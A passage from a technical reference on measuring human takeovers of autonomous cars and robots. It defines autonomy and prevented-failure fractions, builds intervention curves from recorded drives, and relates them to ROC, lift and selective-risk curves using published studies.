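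The robots in the same study sometimes had to wait because the person was busy with another one. The average wait was 25.8 steps per robot under ThriftyDAgger and 38.4 under SafeDAgger. If waiting is left out of the total, A is 0.82 for ThriftyDAgger and 0.75 for SafeDAgger. If it is included in the total but not in machine time, A falls to 0.76 and 0.67. The lower figures are more accurate, because a robot that is waiting for a person isn't working alone. However, H then includes some time when nobody is helping the robot, so an operator planning staffing also needs a record of the hours people work.

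A car that pulls over by itself is still under machine control, so it could reach an A of 1 by parking at the first sign of difficulty. A workable rule is to count a stop as machine time if the machine can end it, and as waiting from the start if only a person can. Reports should give the distance covered or the number of tasks completed alongside A, so that a machine that slows or stops too readily doesn't look very capable. A crash that the machine avoids by its own braking doesn't count toward P, because it doesn't occur in the drives without takeovers.

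Figures with similar names may measure different things. Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016), in *The STRANDS Project*, report an "autonomy percentage" for robots that patrolled offices and assisted in a care home. This is the share of permitted operating time that a robot spent on its tasks, and it ranged from 18 to 54 percent over four deployments. The robots spent the remaining time mostly charging or broken down, so a low percentage doesn't mean that people were driving them.

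The longest run in that project lasted 28 days. A run ended when a robot broke down beyond recovery or needed expert help it hadn't requested, but not when it hit something with its bumper and had to ask a passer-by to push it clear. In the two 2015 deployments, the robots recorded 325 such recovery attempts, 177 of them successful.

### When the clock runs

Telrandhe and Sharma paused the session clock while a person was helping, so both rules received the same amount of robot time. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) kept the clock running during help and while the developers restored the robots after a collision. They gave 12 participants 25 minutes to clear six pieces of rubbish with two robots. The robots cleared nothing by themselves, an average of 1.6 pieces when they could request help, and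 2.7 when the participant controlled them throughout.

A clock that keeps running during human help measures how much work gets done in a fixed period, including the time lost to help. A clock that pauses during help makes it easier to compare what the robots did with equal opportunities. Either can be used to calculate A, provided the total includes the human time. On Telrandhe and Sharma's figures, adding the human time back gives an A of 0.96 for the simple rule and 0.85 for the retry limit. Without it, A would be 1 for both.

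A drive ends when a failure occurs, so the time spent repairing the damage is left out of A. Under this rule, only the retry limit's own calls count as takeovers in the robot-practice study, which raises A from 0.85 to 0.99. Repairs can still take a lot of time, as that 130-second repair shows, and a policy that prevents failures saves some of it, so the results should report repair time separately.

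A crash also leaves less time over which to measure A. Suppose a robot makes ten attempts that would each last ten minutes, but five fail after one minute, so the recordings contain 55 minutes of operation. A policy that calls a person 30 seconds before each failure uses 2.5 minutes of human time. Its A in replay, which scores a policy on recorded drives, is therefore 52.5 ÷ 55, or 0.95.

In a closed-loop test, the rescued attempts would continue. If the person fixed each problem in 30 seconds and handed back control, the total would be 100 minutes and A would be 0.975. If the person had to finish all five attempts, human time would be 47.5 minutes and A would be 0.525. The recordings can't show which would happen, because they stop at the failure.

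For replay, the simplest consistent rule is to count recorded time up to the failure and use the same total for every threshold. Under this rule, A describes human involvement only in the recorded drives. Closed-loop tests should use the actual elapsed time. Both kinds of results should include the total hours, because a machine that never calls a human has an A of 1 even if it crashes after a minute.

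### What road fleets report

Much of the public data on test fleets has consisted of disengagement counts. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues analysed early reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) from September 2014 to November 2016. In that period, 144 vehicles from 12 manufacturers drove 1,116,605 miles autonomously, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents.

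A can't be calculated from these counts, because they don't include how long the person drove after each disengagement. In the first reporting period, Mercedes-Benz had 1,024 disengagements in 1,739 autonomous miles. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, that is 87 hours of autonomous driving. A would be 0.96 if the driver kept control for 12.5 seconds each time, as on the San Diego campus, and 0.50 if the driver kept control for five minutes.

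The counts also don't give P, which requires the number of crashes that the takeovers averted. Waymo's disengagements fell from 341 in the first period to 123 in the second, while its autonomous mileage rose by half. Miles per disengagement therefore rose fourfold, from about 1,200 to 5,200. But reported accidents rose from 9 to 16, a slight increase per mile. There were too few accidents to establish a change in safety, but they give no sign of a fourfold improvement. The drivers may have become less cautious, or the software may have improved mainly in situations that were never dangerous. To estimate P, an analyst would have to simulate what would have happened without each disengagement.

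California continued to collect the counts for another decade. The California DMV published reports covering more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The state's new rules took effect on April 28, 2026, according to a background paper for a California State Assembly (2026) hearing.

Besides system failures, companies must now report hard braking, miles travelled and immobilisations, in which a vehicle gets stuck, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Hard braking and immobilisations are useful additions because A doesn't count either when no person takes control. But counts of events and miles still don't measure how long people spend helping.

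That duration matters most for driverless fleets, which rely on remote staff instead of a safety driver. The new rules set licensing and training standards for these staff and distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants. Remote drivers control the vehicle, so their time in control counts as a takeover. An assistant may only answer a question, such as whether the car can pass a parked lorry. The time until the answer arrives counts as machine time if the car keeps driving and as waiting if it stands still.

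An operator could calculate A from its own logs by adding the time spent on remote driving and waiting, then dividing by operating time. An outsider could not do this with the measures in the DMV's announcement. A would also show how much a fleet depends on people. If remote staff drove each car for 2 percent of its operating time, a fleet of 1,000 cars on the road would occupy an average of 20 people at a time, and more would have to be on duty to handle simultaneous requests.

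## Drawing the curve from recorded drives

Once P and A are defined, an analyst can plot one against the other as the threshold varies. Each threshold is a different intervention policy and gives one point. The literature has no settled name for this plot, so this reference calls it the intervention curve.

Replay is the easiest way to get many points on the curve, because one set of recordings can be reused for every threshold, whereas a closed-loop test needs new drives for each. However, replay can't show how a drive would have continued after a takeover.

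The procedure has seven steps.

1. Record drives in which nobody takes over, including those that end well, and store the warning score at every time step.
2. Define the failure event and the credit rule, then find the latest useful takeover, t*, for each failure.
3. Choose a hand-back rule, which determines when a takeover ends.
4. Pick a threshold and go through each drive in order. Start a takeover at the first step where the score exceeds the threshold, mark every step as human until the hand-back rule returns control, and then look for the next alarm.
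5. Calculate A from the marked steps. For P, count the failures for which a takeover began by t* and was still in progress at the moment of failure.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for thresholds ranging from above every recorded score to below every one.
7. Plot P on the vertical axis against A on the horizontal axis.

The result can change only when the threshold passes a recorded score, so 1,000 scores give at most 1,001 different points.

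### Recording the failures

Drives that continue until a crash usually come from simulators. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), for example, comes with 765 labelled episodes in which a simulated car collided or left the road. The simulator could add rain, snow or darkness during a drive.

Engineers can sometimes identify a real vehicle's failures without a crash by running a more reliable system alongside the one under test. Daftry and colleagues did this with a forest drone whose navigation software estimated distances from a single camera. During data collection, they also estimated distances with a stereo pair of cameras. They treated the stereo results as correct and scored the single-camera system by the share of possible flight paths it correctly labelled clear or blocked.

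Ordinary test drives with a safety driver are easier to collect, but the driver's movements can reveal an upcoming takeover to the model. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 162 hours of everyday driving with driver-assistance systems, including 1,793 takeovers. They trained models to predict each takeover up to three seconds ahead, then set the threshold to allow one false alarm per hour. At that setting, the best model predicted 28 percent of takeovers. But its inputs included pedal and steering signals, and drivers often start to brake or steer before the automation switches off. When the team hid those signals and ended the data at least a second before the driver's first movement, the models predicted at most 2 percent. An intervention curve based on the 28 percent would mostly credit the policy for detecting takeovers that had already begun.

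The recordings must also include the data used to compute the warning score. Storing a network's internal activations at every step takes a lot of space and may be unnecessary. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, compared scores computed from internal activations with those computed from information visible outside the network. For a network that draws lane maps from camera images, the area under the ROC curve was 0.780 with internal activations and 0.825 with the finished map alone. For a network that plans a car's path, it was 0.868 with internal activations and 0.924 with the planned path, the driving command and the car's own motion. Adding the activations to the visible information gave no clear improvement for either network. Other networks may differ, but an analyst who has only the recorded outputs can still draw a useful curve.

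### When the person hands back

The simplest hand-back rule is to end each takeover after a fixed time. In a driving simulator, *TakeAD* (2025) starts a takeover when the driving network's steering differs from an expert program's by more than a set amount. It ends the takeover after two seconds, which gives the car time to return to stable driving.

Another option is to return control as soon as the warning score drops below the threshold. SafeDAgger does this, but its takeovers can be very short because the score may dip briefly before the trouble is over. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) lengthened takeovers by setting a stricter limit for handing back control than for taking over. Control engineers call the gap between the two limits a hysteresis band, and thermostats use one to keep a heater from switching on and off every few seconds. With this change and some random noise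 added to the supervisor's actions during training, switches between robot and supervisor fell by an average of 60 percent on three simulated tasks.

LazyDAgger decides when to return control to the robot by comparing the robot's proposed action with the supervisor's. Recordings without takeovers contain no supervisor actions, so replay can't use this test. An analyst could instead return control once the warning score falls below a lower limit, but the recorded car keeps heading for the crash throughout the imagined takeover. Its score may stay high when a real driver would have steered clear and lowered it. Replay would then overestimate how long takeovers last.

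A fixed length avoids that problem, although someone has to justify the number. Any such rule is part of the policy, and changing it moves the whole curve.

### Ten drives and three thresholds

An invented example shows the calculation. Ten drives last 100 seconds each, with one time step per second, for a total of 1,000 seconds. Drives 1 to 4 end in a crash at second 100, and the other six reach their goal. Every takeover lasts ten seconds.

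Suppose the latest useful takeover begins at second 97, three seconds before the crash, as in the earlier example of a car braking from 50 kilometres an hour on a dry road. A ten-second takeover that begins before second 91 ends before the crash, so a takeover must begin between seconds 91 and 97 to count as successful. In this example, all the successful takeovers begin at second 91 and last until second 100.

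The table gives the second at which each takeover begins.

| Drive | Ending | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crash | 91 | 91 | 11, 51, 91 |
| 2 | Crash | none | 31, 91 | 31, 61, 91 |
| 3 | Crash | none | 91 | 21, 71, 91 |
| 4 | Crash | none | none | 16, 45, 91 |
| 5 | Goal | 41 | 41 | 12, 41, 81 |
| 6 | Goal | none | 21 | 21, 48, 76 |
| 7 | Goal | none | 56 | 5, 33, 56 |
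| 8 | Goal | none | none | 14, 37, 88 |
| 9 | Goal | none | 71 | 26, 52, 71 |
| 10 | Goal | none | none | 9, 44, 63 |

In drive 2, at the middle threshold of 0.6, the score first exceeds the threshold at second 31, so the person controls the car from second 31 to second 40. If the score is also above 0.6 at seconds 32 and 33, nothing changes, because the person already has control. The machine drives from second 41 to second 90. At second 91 the score exceeds 0.6 again, and the person drives until second 100. This second takeover averts the crash. The first does not count as preventing a failure, but its ten seconds still count as human time.

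The strict threshold, 0.9, produces two takeovers across the ten drives. They last 10 seconds each, 20 seconds in total, so A is 980 ÷ 1,000, or 0.98. They avert one of the four crashes, so P is 0.25. The same arithmetic gives the other points.

| Threshold | Takeovers | Human seconds | Crashes averted | A | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above every score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 (strict) | 2 | 20 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
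| 0.6 (middle) | 8 | 80 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 (loose) | 30 | 300 | 4 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Below every score | 10 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, each takeover lasts for a whole drive, because the alarm sounds again the moment the ten seconds are up.

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one prevents two more crashes for 60 more seconds of human driving, or 30 seconds per crash. Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one prevents one more crash and takes another 220 seconds. The curve is therefore steep near the right and flattens towards the left.

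### Reading the plot

The curve starts at the bottom right, where the machine does all the driving and nobody prevents any failures. It ends at the left edge, where a person does all the driving and P reaches its maximum, which is 1 if every failure was avoidable and lower otherwise. In between, a good policy prevents many failures while leaving the machine in control most of the time, so its points lie towards the top right.

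Some researchers put the human fraction, H, on the horizontal axis instead. This reverses the plot from left to right, so the curve starts at the bottom left and good policies lie towards the top left. The three thresholds in the example would then be at H = 0.02, 0.08 and 0.30, with the same heights.

The straight line between two neighbouring points shows the average results of mixing their thresholds across drives. For example, if an operator used the strict threshold on a randomly chosen half of the drives and the middle threshold on the rest, A would average 0.95 and P would average 0.50, which is halfway along the line.

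### The curve of a perfect policy

No policy in the example can reach the top right corner, where A and P are both 1. Even a policy that identified exactly the four drives that would crash would have to call a person for ten seconds in each. That takes 4 × 10 = 40 seconds, so its A is 0.96 at a P of 1.

A perfect policy could also be told to prevent only some of the crashes. Averting one, two or three would put its A at 0.99, 0.98 or 0.97. For N avoidable failures in a total time T, with takeovers of length L, the smallest human fraction that can prevent a fraction P of them is

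H = P × N × L ÷ T

This line from the bottom right corner up to (0.96, 1) is the perfect-policy curve for the example, and no policy can lie to the right of it. At the middle threshold, the policy prevents three crashes with 80 seconds of human driving, when 30 seconds would have been enough.

The perfect-policy curve depends on the hand-back rule. With takeovers of 20 seconds, the best A at a P of 1 would be 0.92. Late alarms can also make the curve look better than it should. If every successful takeover began at second 97, the recordings would contain only four seconds of each takeover before the crash, and A would rise to 0.984. A real driver who had just avoided the crash would stay in control for another six seconds. Counting the full ten seconds for each takeover corrects this error.

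When failures are rare, the perfect-policy curve is almost a vertical line at A = 1. Waymo's cars around Phoenix had one actual or simulated contact in about 130,000 miles. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is one contact in about 4,300 hours. One ten-second takeover per contact would be less than a millionth of the driving time. An A of 0.999 would mean more than four hours of human driving per contact, yet it would look almost perfect on an ordinary plot. Plotting H on a logarithmic scale makes such differences visible.

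Sets of recordings often contain a far higher proportion of crashes than real driving does, which makes a policy look better than it is. In the example, four drives in ten crash. Suppose that only four in a thousand crashed in service, but that drives of each kind otherwise resembled the recorded ones. At the middle threshold, a person controls 10 percent of the time in drives that would crash and 6.7 percent in the others. With the drives weighted to match service, A would be 0.933, slightly higher than before, but a perfect policy would reach 0.9996. The middle threshold therefore uses about 170 times as much human time as a perfect policy in service, compared with twice as much in the recordings. P stays at 0.75, so the policy's point on the plot hardly moves even though the policy falls much further short of a perfect one. It is therefore worth weighting the drives to match expected use,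 or at least drawing the perfect-policy curve on the same plot.

### A published curve for driving

Hecker and colleagues drew a closely related curve from about 150,000 short sequences of recorded driving in Switzerland. They used the third of the sequences held out for testing, and again counted a failure wherever the network would deviate too far from the human driver within the next two seconds.

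They ranked the test scenes by predicted risk and handed the riskiest to the human driver, varying the human's share of driving time from 1 to 100 percent. They then plotted the percentage of failures removed against the percentage of human driving time, so good policies lie towards the top left. For comparison, they plotted handovers chosen by dropout uncertainty and handovers made at regular intervals regardless of the road, which should remove failures in about the same proportion as the time they cover. The trained predictor did better than both.

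A table in the paper gives the "safety gain" over regular intervals. For the loosest definition of failure, a margin of 10 degrees or 5 kilometres an hour, the gain is 52.5 percent when the human drives 10 percent of the time and 349.9 percent when the human drives 40 percent.

The 349.9 percent figure can't mean that the predictor removes 349.9 percent more failures than regular handovers do. Regular handovers covering 40 percent of the time should remove about 40 percent of failures, so 349.9 percent more would be about 180 percent of all failures. By the same calculation, the row for 35 percent human driving would give 122 percent.

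The figures make sense if the gain is the number of failures left by regular handovers divided by the number left by the predictor. Regular handovers would leave about 60 percent of failures, so a gain of 4.499 would mean the predictor leaves 60 ÷ 4.499, or about 13 percent, and prevents the other 87 percent. This reading is an inference, because the paper doesn't give the formula next to the table.

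The results support reading the gain as a comparison of remaining failures. Because the riskiest scenes go to the human first, each further handover should remove fewer failures than the last. Under this reading, the first 10 percent of human driving removes 41 percent of failures, and going from 25 to 30 percent removes only 6 percent more. The other reading gives the opposite pattern, with 15 percent removed at the start and 25 percent more in the later step.

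The next table converts the published gains into the percentage of failures removed, using the inferred formula.

| Human driving time | Regular intervals | Margin 5° or 2 km/h | Margin 7° or 3 km/h | Margin 10° or 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% | 27% | 41% |
| 25% | 25% | 37% | 54% | 70% |
| 40% | 40% | 56% | 72% | 87% |

The predictor appears much better with the loosest margin. Hecker and colleagues suggest that noise in the recorded steering and speed matters too much when the margin is tight. The perfect-policy curve could also explain the difference. A tighter margin turns more scenes into failures, and a person who drives 40 percent of the time can't remove failures from more than 40 percent of the scenes. If 60 percent of scenes failed under the tightest margin, even a perfect predictor would remove only 17 percent of failures with 10 percent human driving, and 67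 percent with 40 percent. The actual predictor's 16 and 56 percent would then be quite good. Both explanations could be true, and we can't distinguish them from the gains alone.

### How far that curve is from an intervention curve

Hecker and colleagues decided whether to hand over each scene separately, with no minimum takeover length and no hand-back rule. Human time was therefore the share of scenes handed over, so they could set it directly. With this method, a real driver might have received control for a quarter of a second at a time.

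Their rule also credits handovers more generously than the one used here. A scene counts as a failure even if the deviation is happening at that moment, and handing the scene to the driver removes the failure immediately. A driver who needs two seconds to react would be too late for almost any failure within a two-second horizon, unless the preceding scenes had also gone to the driver.

The driver's own actions define what is correct in this test, so the human can't fail, and the curve must reach 100 percent when the human drives all the time. The driving network also had no route to follow, so it often failed at junctions because it had no information about which way the driver meant to turn. Handing control to the human at junctions would remove many of these failures without making anyone safer.

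Ranking all the test scenes together works for drawing a curve, but a car on the road needs a threshold chosen in advance because it can't rank scenes it hasn't encountered yet. Advani and colleagues therefore chose their threshold using only training data, then measured performance on separate validation data.

Their own plot for the lane-map network has a different vertical axis, the failure rate among the frames the machine keeps. With the score based on the finished map, this rate was 32.9 percent after they rejected the riskiest 20 percent of frames and 23.5 percent after they rejected the riskiest 40 percent, a relative drop of 29 percent. But the machine also kept fewer frames, so its failures as a share of all frames fell by 46 percent, from 0.80 × 32.9 = 26.3 percent to 0.60 × 23.5 = 14.1 percent. P depends on the number of failures, so a reader has to make this conversion before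 comparing the two kinds of plot.

### Safety and human time in separate plots

Many studies contain the data needed to draw an intervention curve but don't draw one. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger and tested it in a car-racing simulator. A network steered the car from camera images, imitating a program that had access to the exact position of everything on the track. When a smaller safety network predicted that the two would differ by more than 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, the program took control, standing in for a human driver.

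In these closed-loop tests, the car attempted up to three laps on each of three test tracks. Zhang and Cho report that the steering network drove perfectly with this help, even before any SafeDAgger training. The program was in control for 7.11 percent of the time on empty tracks and 10.81 percent in traffic, which gives A values of 0.93 and 0.89, respectively.

Zhang and Cho plotted completed laps and damage per lap in one figure and the program's share of the driving in another. Both figures show how the results changed over successive rounds of training, so neither shows the trade-off between the two quantities. They also used a single threshold throughout, which gives one point for each trained network. Drawing the curve would require repeating the tests at several thresholds and counting the same kind of failure each time. Leaving the track would be a suitable failure to count, since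 it ended the run. Damage builds up with every bump, so it would need a cut-off above which a run counts as a failure.

After three rounds of SafeDAgger training, the steering network drove perfectly without help. P is then undefined because there are no failures to divide by. A could still be well below 1 if the safety network kept triggering interventions that the car no longer needed.

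## When each time step is decided alone, the curve and the ROC curve agree

Moving a threshold across the same warning scores produces both the intervention curve and the ROC curve. In one simple case, the two contain the same information. Suppose nothing that happens at one time step affects any other. A step is positive if a failure happens there unless a person has control, and negative otherwise. An alarm gives the person control for that step only.

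When each time step is decided alone, each positive step is one failure, and handing that step over prevents the failure. So P is the share of positive steps that raise an alarm, which is the true-positive rate (TPR). The human fraction, H, is the share of all steps that raise an alarm. Since some alarms are false, H also depends on the false-positive rate (FPR).

### From alarm rates to human time

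Let π stand for the share of steps that are positive. Out of T steps, πT are positive, and the alarm sounds on TPR × πT of them. The other (1 − π)T steps are negative, and the alarm sounds on FPR × (1 − π)T of those. Adding the two and dividing by T gives

H = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR

This formula turns a ROC curve into an intervention curve with H on the horizontal axis. It keeps each point's height, multiplies its horizontal coordinate by 1 − π, and then applies a shear that moves the point right by π times its height.

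The bottom left and top right corners stay in place, as does the diagonal between them, because H equals r whenever both rates equal r. The top left corner, which marks perfect separation, moves to H = π, because a person must control every positive step to prevent every failure.

The calculation also works backwards:

FPR = (H − π·TPR) ÷ (1 − π)

Anyone who knows π can therefore recover the ROC curve from the intervention curve. If one score has a lower false-positive rate than another at every true-positive rate, it also needs less human time at every P.

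At any given height, the horizontal distance between the two curves is π(TPR − FPR), which is at most π, so the curves converge as positive steps become rarer. But even a small distance can be large compared with H, especially near the left edge, where a fleet operator would want to be. The relative difference between H and the false-positive rate is small only when most alarms are false.

### The ten drives, one second at a time

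The ten recorded drives in the earlier example contain 1,000 one-second steps, and four of the drives end in a crash. Labelling the last 10 seconds before each crash as positive gives 40 positive steps and 960 negative ones, so π is 0.04.

| Threshold | Correct alarm steps | False alarm steps | TPR | FPR | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (strict) | 2 | 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.6 (middle) | 6 | 5 | 15% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
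| 0.3 (loose) | 20 | 26 | 50% | 2.7% | 4.6% |

At the middle threshold, the alarm sounds on 11 of the 1,000 steps, or 1.1 percent. The formula gives the same result: 0.04 × 0.15 + 0.96 × 0.0052 = 0.006 + 0.005 = 0.011. More than half of the human time comes from correct alarms, so estimating H from the false-positive rate alone would give less than half of its true value.

With ten-second takeovers, the same threshold gave an H of 0.08 and a P of 0.75. Both are much lower here because each alarm gives a person control for only one second, and P is now the share of the 40 positive seconds under human control.

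### The same curve in marketing

Marketing analysts use a curve of this kind to decide whom to contact. *ROC Curve, Lift Chart and Calibration Plot* (Vuk and Curk, 2006) describes an agency that wants to advertise only to households that are likely to buy. The agency scores every household, contacts those above a threshold, and plots the number of buyers it reaches against the share of households it contacts. Each advertisement corresponds to a step of human control, and each buyer corresponds to a failure.

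When the vertical axis shows the share of all buyers, the plot is a cumulative gains chart. In an example from *Lift Up and Act! Classifier Performance in Resource-Constrained Applications* (2019), the top-scoring half of the records contains nearly 80 percent of the positives. The name varies by field. *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) uses "lift chart" for a plot of the true-positive rate against the share of cases flagged, and recommends it for wider use. Credit analysts call the plot a cumulative accuracy profile, and their positives are the borrowers who default. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) calculates the share of borrowers with each rating as a weighted sum over defaulters and non-defaulters, just as the formula for H adds up positive and negative steps.

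Vuk and Curk point out that the agency often doesn't know how many potential buyers exist. Without that number it can't calculate a true-positive rate, but it can still count the buyers it reaches. The operator of a working fleet has a similar problem, because nobody observes the crashes that would have happened without takeovers. Replay avoids this problem because the recordings contain every failure.

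Hecker and colleagues' curve for Swiss driving is also a cumulative gains curve, because they ranked the scenes by risk and decided each one separately. H can't be less than π·TPR, so π, the share of scenes that were failures, can't be more than H ÷ TPR. If the inferred formula for their published gains is right, handing over 10 percent of the time with their loosest margin removed about 41 percent of failures, so at most 10 ÷ 41, or about 24 percent, of the scenes can have been failures. With the tightest margin, the limit is about 63 percent.

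Recovering their ROC curve would require knowing π. At that same point, the false-positive rate would be about 7 percent if a tenth of the scenes were failures and about 2 percent if a fifth were.

### Precision and rare failures

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. At the middle threshold in the ten drives, it is 6 ÷ 11, or 55 percent. In terms of the other quantities,

precision = π·TPR ÷ H

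Recall is the true-positive rate, so in this simple case it equals P. A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold varies. If π is known, we can convert each point on that curve to a point on the intervention curve, because H = π × recall ÷ precision.

An analyst can also read precision from the intervention curve. When H is on the horizontal axis, a line from the bottom left corner to any point has slope P ÷ H, which equals precision ÷ π. Marketing analysts call this ratio lift. At the middle threshold it is 0.15 ÷ 0.011, or about 14, so a step with an alarm is about 14 times as likely to be positive as an average step.

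The next table keeps the two rates at their middle-threshold values, 15 percent and 0.52 percent, and changes only π.

| Share of positive steps (π) | H | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.8% | 97% |
| 4% (the ten drives) | 1.1% | 55% |
| 0.4% | 0.58% | 10% |
| 0.04% | 0.53% | 1.1% |

As positive steps become rarer, H approaches the false-positive rate and precision falls towards zero. The ROC curve is the same in every row. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives this invariance in general, as well as how the precision–recall curve depends on π.

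The property holds only if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, and a different mix of drives can change that distribution. In the example, the middle threshold gives one false alarm in the 360 safe seconds of the drives that crash and four in the 600 seconds of the drives that don't. The last row corresponds to a fleet in which four drives in a thousand crash. If almost all of the fleet's drives were like the example's crash-free ones, the false-positive rate would rise from 0.52 to about 0.67 percent, and the ROC curve would move too.

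### Classifiers that may decline to answer

A classifier that can decline to answer faces the same decision as a car that can call a person. Researchers call this setting selective prediction or selective classification. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the usual definitions. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers, and selective risk is its average error on those cases. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies the same definitions to language models.

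If declining means handing over a time step, coverage is the autonomous fraction, A. The failures left to the machine are the positive steps that raised no alarm, so

selective risk = π(1 − P) ÷ A

At the middle threshold, the machine keeps 989 steps, 34 of them positive, so the selective risk is 3.4 percent. At the loose threshold, it keeps 954 steps, 20 of them positive, and the risk falls to 2.1 percent.

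Selective risk can mislead when coverage is very low. Suppose a person controls 999 of the 1,000 steps, and the one step left to the machine is positive. Selective risk is then 100 percent, although the person controls 39 of the 40 positive steps and P is 0.975.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure without this problem. This measure, generalized risk, divides the undetected failures by all cases, including those the classifier declined. Here it equals π(1 − P), so plotting it against A gives the intervention curve turned upside down and scaled by π. In the extreme example, the generalized risk is 0.1 percent. According to *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), the area under the generalized risk curve is a linear function of the area under the ROC curve when the classifier's overall accuracy is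 fixed.

Current work on driving still uses selective risk. In 2026, Advani and colleagues reported how often a lane-map network failed on the frames it kept, which is selective risk measured frame by frame. Multiplying their figures by coverage, as the comparison with P required, converts them to generalized risk.

Daftry and colleagues drew an early robotics version of the risk–coverage curve in 2016. They sorted images from forest flights by predicted reliability, discarded a growing share of the least reliable, and plotted the average error in the estimated distances for the rest. A score unrelated to reliability would leave this error unchanged on average. Their trained predictor gave lower errors than that, and lower errors than the distance software's own estimate of its uncertainty. Because the error was continuous, calculating P would require a cut-off above which an image counts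 as a failure.

The team set aside 10,000 of its 60,000 images for validation. They kept whole sequences together because a random split would have put nearly identical neighbouring frames in both sets. This similarity is also a reason to doubt that real time steps are ever fully independent.

### Studies that scored moments before a failure

In a 2018 study, Michelmore and colleagues tested how far ahead a network's uncertainty could predict a simulated crash. They let the car drive until it crashed, looked up the uncertainty a fixed number of seconds earlier, and labelled that value "crashed". For comparison, they recorded the uncertainty at the same interval before moments of normal driving. They drew a separate ROC curve for each interval of 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds, including values up to a quarter of a second either side.

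Three seconds worked best, with the true- and false-positive rates of 73 and 28 percent mentioned earlier. These rates don't determine H, because the team collected the "crashed" and "not crashed" moments separately. With equal numbers of each, the alarm would sound on about half the moments. If only one moment in a thousand came before a crash, H would be 0.28, almost exactly the false-positive rate. Catching 73 percent of the dangerous moments would then leave the machine in control only 72 percent of the time.

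A fixed interval also matches the timing of the warnings poorly. In the first five crashes, the clearest peak in uncertainty came between 1.2 and 5.2 seconds before impact, and only one of the five peaks was within a quarter of a second of the three-second mark.

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied similar predictions in two games. One was a five-by-five grid with a goal and a square of lava. The catastrophe was stepping onto the lava, which happened exactly one step after the decision that caused it, so it made sense to decide each step separately. A classifier trained to block dangerous moves reduced catastrophes on unseen grids. With more than 100 training grids, however, it also reduced the number of grids solved, perhaps because it blocked too many safe moves.

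The other game was CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin and can fall into lava. Kenton and colleagues trained five copies of the game-playing program separately. Each copy estimated the future reward from the current position, and the warning score combined the average of the five estimates with their spread. They tested the score on one attempt at each of 1,000 new levels.

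A fall within the next step was much easier to predict than a fall within the next ten. The spread of the estimates helped most with one-step predictions after training on only 10 levels, and it helped less with longer windows or more training levels. Changing the window also changes π, because a ten-step window can label up to ten times as many steps positive.

But the easier prediction is of little use to a person. Once the character has jumped towards the lava, nothing can save it, so an alarm one step before the fall usually comes in mid-air. That alarm would count as a success in the true-positive rate but not in P, under the credit rule adopted here. The two are equal only if a takeover would still help at every step labelled positive.

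Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, varied the warning window for a simulated car. They counted collisions, crossings into the opposite lane and driving onto the kerb as failures. An alarm was correct if a failure followed within the window, which was 3, 5 or 10 time steps (roughly 1.0, 1.7 or 3.3 seconds). An alarm two seconds before a collision would be false under the two shorter windows and correct under the longest. Shortening the window turned more early warnings into false positives, although the car and its scores were unchanged.

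Their combined uncertainty score, which included how abruptly the predictions changed from one step to the next, did better than the simple spread of the steering or throttle predictions. The ROC curves also differed between following the road, turning and going straight on at a junction, so a single threshold would give a different true-positive rate in each situation. The team tested mainly on routes where the car was already known to fail, which raises π, and therefore H and precision, above their values in ordinary driving.

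To collect new training data, Cui and colleagues handed control to human drivers when the total uncertainty over a short run of frames passed a threshold. Each alarm then depended on earlier frames, so the time steps were no longer decided alone.

*Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a more recent driving study, used a more objective label. For each moment in a recorded drive, a program searched for a path that would avoid a collision, assuming that the surrounding vehicles would have moved as recorded regardless of the evasive manoeuvre. A collision became unavoidable at the first moment when no such path existed, and a good score should have triggered an alarm by then.

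The team compared three scores on 5,050 simulated motorway drives of 400 metres, 50 of which ended in a crash. Time-to-collision covered only the vehicle ahead. PCM assumed that nearby vehicles would hold their speed and heading while the car tried to avoid them. MPrISM assumed that another vehicle would make the most dangerous move possible. MPrISM had the largest area under the ROC curve and the highest recall, but its precision was generally lower. In one crash, it warned of a vehicle cutting in that the other two scores missed. On another drive, it raised a false alarm when a vehicle merely moved into the next lane.

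Yan and colleagues drew precision–recall curves as well as ROC curves because dangerous moments are rare. But their simulated data had about one crash every 40 kilometres, roughly 5,000 times the rate of actual and simulated contacts that Schwall and colleagues found for Waymo's cars. If the true-positive and false-positive rates stayed the same, a precision of 50 percent in the simulation would fall to about 0.02 percent at Waymo's rate.

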